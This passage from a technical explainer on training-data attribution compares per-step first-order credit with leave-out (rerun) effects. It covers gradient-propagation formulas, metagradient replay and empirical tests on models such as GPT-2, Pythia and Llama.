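Without the first displacement, the other three would end at x = 0.875, close to the best value of 1. But gradient descent wouldn't repeat those displacements. Starting from x = 0, it is further from the proxy's minimum, so it takes longer steps and nearly catches up with the original run. The last step has the same figure in every column because leaving it out can't change any later steps.

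Leave-out effects don't add up to the total change in loss. When training is rerun without each step in turn, the effects sum to +0.4063, although the full run lowered the loss by 0.1172. If the run continues until x settles at 2, every leave-out effect is zero, because a rerun with one step missing also settles at 2. The credits in this longer run are still −0.5 for the first step and +0.5 for the rest together. Someone who looked only at leave-out effects would conclude that no step mattered, and would miss that training passed the best value of T on the way.

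When identical steps build up a drift, leave-out effects have the advantage of being the same for each step. In the earlier example, 100 steps each raise y by 0.01 and the target loss contains ½y², so the credits rise from 0.00005 for the first step to 0.00995 for the last. If the proxy ignores y, skipping any one step leaves y at 0.99 and lowers the final loss by 0.00995. The leave-out effects sum to 0.995, nearly twice the true increase of 0.5, because each interaction between two steps is counted in full for both.

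### How the later steps respond

Let Δ be the original run's parameters minus the rerun's. Just after the omitted step, Δ equals the displacement δₜ. Under plain gradient descent, the next update subtracts η∇P in each run, and the two gradients differ by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian of the proxy loss. Δ therefore becomes about (I − ηH)Δ, where I is the identity matrix.

Every remaining update multiplies the gap by another such matrix. At the end of the run, a dot product with the target gradient converts the gap into a difference in loss:

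leave-out effect of step t ≈ ∇T(θ_N)·(I − ηH_N₋₁) … (I − ηHₜ₊₁) δₜ.

The first-order credit of the same step is ∇T(θₜ)·δₜ. It uses the target gradient at the time of the step instead of at the end, and it omits the matrices. Both differences matter in the four-step run. The target gradient is −1 at the start and +0.875 at the end, so the first step's credit and its leave-out effect have opposite signs. Each of the three later updates halves the first step's displacement, which shrinks from 1 to 0.125. The product 0.875 × 0.125 is about 0.109, close to the true leave-out effect of 0.1016.

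In a direction where the proxy has curvature λ, each update multiplies the gap by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ = 0.01, less than a twentieth of the gap is left after 300 updates. If λ is zero, the gap stays the same. If the proxy curves downwards and ηλ = −0.01, the gap grows about twentyfold in 300 updates. At the edge of stability, where ηλ is about 2 in the sharpest direction, the gap along that direction stays about the same size but changes sign at every update.

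Where the loss curves downward, leaving out a step can change the final loss by far more than the step's credit. Let both losses be −½x² near x = 0, and let η = 0.1. An unusual batch moves x from 0 to 0.01, which lowers the loss by 0.00005. Each of the next 50 updates multiplies x by 1.1, so x reaches 1.17 and the loss falls to −0.69. Without the unusual batch, x would have stayed at 0, so the leave-out effect of that first move is −0.69, almost 14,000 times its credit. The chronological split gives nearly all the credit to the 50 ordinary gradient steps that followed.

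Training may use an example many times, and each use opens a gap of its own. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, worked out the combined gap near a trained model, where they could treat the Hessian as constant. The gaps add up in proportion to

η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …],

which approaches the inverse of H if the updates shrink the gap in every direction. This is how the classical influence function arises, the one that uses only the final model. Deep networks can also have directions of downward curvature, in which the sum grows without limit. Ma and Nyarko therefore add a constant to the curvature in every direction, which keeps the sum finite but biases the result.

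On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the estimates had a correlation of only about 0.02 with the measured effects of removing single examples, and 0.49 with the effects of removing whole subsets. Both figures matched or exceeded those of existing methods. The effect of one example is probably too small to stand out from the other differences between training runs.

### Estimating leave-out effects without a rerun

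Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, avoided the need for a fully trained model or a convex loss by retracing the recorded steps of SGD. Suppose that example z is one of n in the batch at step t, and that a rerun uses the same batches in the same order but leaves z out of that one update. If the rerun ends at θ′_N, then

T(θ′_N) − T(θ_N) ≈ (η/n) ∇T(θ_N)·(I − ηH_N₋₁) … (I − ηHₜ₊₁) ∇ℓ(θₜ, z),

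where ℓ is the training loss on the example. The right-hand side is the SGD-influence of z. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, call the left-hand side the trajectory-specific leave-one-out, because everything about the run stays fixed except this one contribution. It has the opposite sign to the leave-out effect defined above, so a positive value means that the example helped. Hara and colleagues used the estimate to find harmful training images, and removing those images improved models on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

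Working through the matrices separately for every example would take far too long, so metagradient replay computes the scores of all examples in one backward pass. It multiplies each training example's loss by a weight, normally 1. The final target loss is then a function of these weights, and its gradient with respect to them is the metagradient. *MAGIC* (2025), by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, uses the metagradient to predict the effects of removing data.

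The pass starts at the end of the run with the vector a_N = ∇T(θ_N). For plain gradient descent, it then calculates

aₜ = (I − ηHₜ)aₜ₊₁

for each earlier step. The vector aₜ gives the sensitivity of the final target loss to a small change in the parameters before step t. The score of z for its use at that step is

−(η/n) aₜ₊₁·∇ℓ(θₜ, z).

With the sign convention used here, TracIn's first-order credit for the same use is −(η/n) ∇T(θₜ)·∇ℓ(θₜ, z). It differs from the replay formula only in using the slope of the target loss at the time of the step instead of the sensitivity of the final target loss. In the four-step run, the sensitivities after steps 1 to 4 are 0.109, 0.219, 0.4375 and 0.875. Multiplying them by the displacements 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 gives 0.109 for every step.

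The backward pass needs the model's states in reverse order, and storing them all would take too much memory. The REPLAY algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) stores only a few and recomputes the others as needed by repeating the updates from the last saved checkpoint (*GUILD*, 2026). *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) says REPLAY takes an amount of computation comparable to training, but *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* says it takes considerably more than training once.

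One metagradient can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset, since the predicted effects add up. The predictions are for one particular model, with its starting values and order of data. *MAGIC* distinguishes this from the more usual task of predicting how a freshly trained model would behave. A method could predict the average over fresh runs perfectly and still be wrong about a specific model.

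Replay works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights on the examples changes the metagradient only slightly. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, is not smooth in its usual form because it divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) used a version that adds a small constant under the root. For their model with 86 million parameters, the scores overflowed without the constant and were accurate over short stretches of training with a constant of 10⁻⁶. With 10⁻⁴ or more, the model never learned the arithmetic they wanted to study. The smoothness requirement can therefore limit which training runs the method can explain.

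### Freezing a layer

Leaving out a whole layer's training is a simpler test, because it needs only one rerun. In ResNet-20, the first and last layers had positive total credit, meaning that their changes added to the loss. Freezing a layer at its random starting values makes its credit zero. If the other layers then kept their credits, the final loss would be lower by the amount the frozen layer had added.

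When Lan and colleagues froze the first layer, the final loss didn't improve. The first layer no longer raised the loss, but the other layers, especially its neighbours, lowered it less. Freezing the first layer can still save computation.

Freezing the last layer did improve the final training loss and test loss, with p-values below 0.001 over ten runs. The neighbouring layers again helped less, but the harm avoided in the last layer outweighed this. Lan and colleagues got similar results by training the last layer at a tenth of the other layers' learning rate. Credit was therefore useful for choosing two layers to test, but it didn't predict which of them it would help to freeze.

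### Discarding stored gradients

The forgetting experiments by Ruscio and colleagues provide a similar test for part of an optimiser. Adam's stored gradients had positive credit for leakage in every run they analysed, which suggests that discarding those gradients would protect the old task. To test this, they set the stored average of gradients to zero at chosen updates and kept the weights, the batch and the rest of Adam's state. They then rescaled the new step to the length of the original one within each block of parameters, so that any difference would come from the step's direction. The rescaling also changes the size of the current gradient's contribution, so the test does more than remove the stored gradients.

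The immediate effect varied between two SmolLM2 runs with different random seeds. At update 8 of one run, the ordinary step raised the old-task loss by 0.080 nats, while the reset step lowered it by 0.036. At the same update of the other run, the ordinary step lowered the loss by 0.038 nats and the reset step lowered it by 0.012.

Ruscio and colleagues also calculated credit at two updates from Pythia runs by integrating the gradient along the ordinary step. At one update, the stored gradients had a credit of +0.403, and the run with the reset had lower losses on both tasks after eight updates. At the other, the stored gradients had a credit of −0.087, and resetting them did harm. The ordinary step lowered the old-task loss by 0.068, while the reset step raised it by 0.128. The sign of the credit matched the result both times, but the researchers had selected these updates for study, so the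 two cases can't show how often it would match.

For a longer test, Ruscio and colleagues reset the stored gradients at updates 8, 32 and 64 and trained each branch for another 32 updates. Averaged over the three starting points, the reset lowered the final old-task loss in all six Adam runs, three with Pythia and three with SmolLM2. In Pythia, the loss was 0.127 nats lower on average, with leakage 0.227 lower and confusion 0.100 higher. In the three Pythia runs for which they had calculated credits, the stored gradients had harmful credit for both components, which matched the direction of the change in leakage but not in confusion.

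The advantage was small or absent among branches that had learned the new task equally well. In Pythia, the reset branches' old-task loss was 0.026 lower at a new-task loss of 1.0, but 0.004 higher at a new-task loss of 0.75. Some of the benefit after 32 updates may therefore come from the reset branches having learned less of the new task.

A single reset is also a brief intervention. Even without it, Adam would have reduced the weight of those stored gradients to about 3% after 32 updates, and the reset branch soon accumulates new ones. Training with no stored average leaves it out more completely. Ruscio and colleagues did this in a separate comparison of optimisers, using the same learning rate for Pythia with and without the average. With it, the old-task loss rose by 0.68, 2.84 and 1.36 nats in three seeds. Without it, the rises were 0.89, 1.12 and 1.46, so forgetting was worse without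 the average in two of the three. The comparison is rough because each model had also learned the old task with the optimiser being tested, so the paired runs started the new task from different models. Still, it provides no evidence that removing the stored gradients throughout training reliably prevents the harm credited to them.

### How well the estimates match actual reruns

Deng and colleagues measured how closely SGD-influence matches the trajectory-specific leave-one-out by removing examples from individual updates, retraining, and calculating the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects. SGD-influence is a formula for plain SGD, but they trained all the models with AdamW. Their corrected version, AdamW-influence, changes the gradient at the chosen step and follows the effect through the parameters and both running averages that AdamW stores.

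The table shows results for a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST, and for two language models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
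| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser and lowering the learning rate both helped in every case, but at the highest rates three of the four models had correlations below 0.3 even with the right optimiser. Most of the remaining error was in the estimated change to the final parameters. The estimate is linear, so it introduces a small error at every update, and these errors accumulate over the rest of the run. For examples removed near the end of training, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at all three learning rates tested on the MNIST networks.

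The version of SGD-influence they tested also replaces the Hessian with an average of products of gradients. Such an average can't represent downward curvature, so this version would miss the kind of growth in the ridge example.

Deng and colleagues derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. The estimate's rank correlation with the true size of the error was 0.83 to 0.89 on the two MNIST networks. It could help users identify which scores to distrust, though Deng and colleagues haven't tested it on language models.

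They also used their method to choose training data, scoring each candidate by its estimated effect on the validation loss K steps later. With K = 0, the score is essentially first-order credit. With K equal to the number of steps left, it covers the same span as the leave-out effect. For the fully connected network, they tried K = 2, 5, 10 and 25. The best K was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. A larger K includes more of the later response but also more estimation error, so setting K to the number of steps left isn't necessarily best.

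Lee and colleagues tested metagradient replay on language models as they learned arithmetic. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and synthetic problems in four formats. The training data included multiplication followed by addition, but they held out addition followed by multiplication and used the loss on the held-out answers as the target. They scored blocks of 512 tokens, removed random sets of blocks, retrained from the same checkpoint with the data in the same order, and compared the predicted changes in loss with the measured ones. In this comparison, a score of 1 means that the predictions ranked the sets perfectly, and 0 is what chance would give.

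Over the full run of the smaller model, 44.7% of the block scores came out as infinite or undefined. The sensitivity vector grew by 0.4% to 0.5% for each step that replay went back, which over 30,518 steps amounts to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, beyond the range of 32-bit numbers. The derivative may be mathematically exact, but at this size it can describe only vanishingly small changes, and removing a whole block is a much larger change. When Lee and colleagues capped the vector's size, all the scores were finite, but their agreement with retraining was only 0.217 and 0.168 in two seeds. Each figure comes from 12 reruns, too few to distinguish a weak relationship from none.

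Short stretches of training gave much better results. For the larger model, Lee and colleagues tested four stretches of 100 steps, with 48 reruns each. The median score was 0.991 for the stretch that started before the arithmetic skill appeared, 0.863 for the one that started as it appeared, 0.992 for the one that started as it grew, and 0.991 for the one that started when the model had nearly mastered it. For the smaller model with 256 blocks per step, scores fell as the stretches got longer, from 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. A setting with only 64 blocks per step scored 0.08. The number of steps and the batch size varied together in some of these tests, so Lee and colleagues don't say which matters more.

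They also tried a simple first-order credit, the dot product between each block's gradient and the target gradient at the start of the stretch. On the same reruns, it scored between −0.08 and 0.21, while replay scored between 0.57 and 0.99. This is the most direct evidence here that first-order credit fails to predict the effect of removing a block, even over short stretches. A full step-by-step account would take the dot product at each step that used the block, which they didn't test here.

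Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them, so a block that was harmful in one run could easily be harmless in another. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks after changing only the batch size, the optimiser or the constant inside AdamW's square root, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Changing the random seed had a similar effect.

The four formats behaved more consistently than individual blocks. Worked examples, which show every intermediate result, made up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks in the first two stretches. The helpful and harmful scores largely cancelled, and the average for each format was small. But when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and trained for eight passes through the rest, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared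 with an average of 148 when they deleted the same number of random blocks instead. Removing one block may do little because similar blocks remain, so adding up small leave-out effects can badly underestimate the effect of removing a whole group. Worked examples also had the same format as the test, which may explain part of the result.

### When the two measures agree, and what each is for

According to the propagation formula, a step's credit is close to its leave-out effect when later updates leave the gap almost unchanged and the target gradient is nearly the same at the end of the run as at the step. Both conditions are more likely to hold late in training, with small steps, and when the step interacts weakly with later ones. If ηλ = 0.01, about 90% of the gap remains after 10 updates. Slow changes in the target gradient can still add up. In the forgetting experiments, consecutive target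 gradients in some runs had a typical cosine of 0.998, a turn of 3.6 degrees. Twenty-five such turns in the same direction would make a right angle, and the first-order credit of an early step would then not predict its effect on the final loss.

Credit does exactly predict the effect of one intervention, stopping training early. The credits of all steps after step t sum to T(θ_N) − T(θₜ₊₁), which is the combined leave-out effect of those steps. In the four-step run, the last three credits sum to +0.3828, so stopping after the first step would have lowered the final target loss by that amount. There is no need to estimate how later steps would change, because none remain. This also holds for a run with a planned decline in the learning rate, although a shorter run with its own plan might have reached a lower target loss than the early checkpoint.

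Credit also takes far less compute to measure than leave-out effects. Measuring the step changes takes one evaluation of the target loss at each point of the run. Measuring every leave-out effect takes a rerun from each step to the end, which averages half the length of the run. For Pythia's 143,000 steps, that equals 71,500 complete training runs. A rerun also requires deciding what leaving out a step means, such as whether the optimiser still stores the skipped gradient and whether the learning-rate schedule moves on. The chronological credits don't require these decisions, because they describe the run that happened.

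Credit can help in choosing interventions even when it is imperfect. For example, GPT2-small trained faster after texts that In-Run Data Shapley scored as harmful were removed. That experiment removed a large group of texts together and didn't check whether each text's credit was accurate.

Credit is the right measure for finding out when the target loss rose and what was moving the parameters at the time, but leave-out effects are better for deciding whether the run would have ended better without something.
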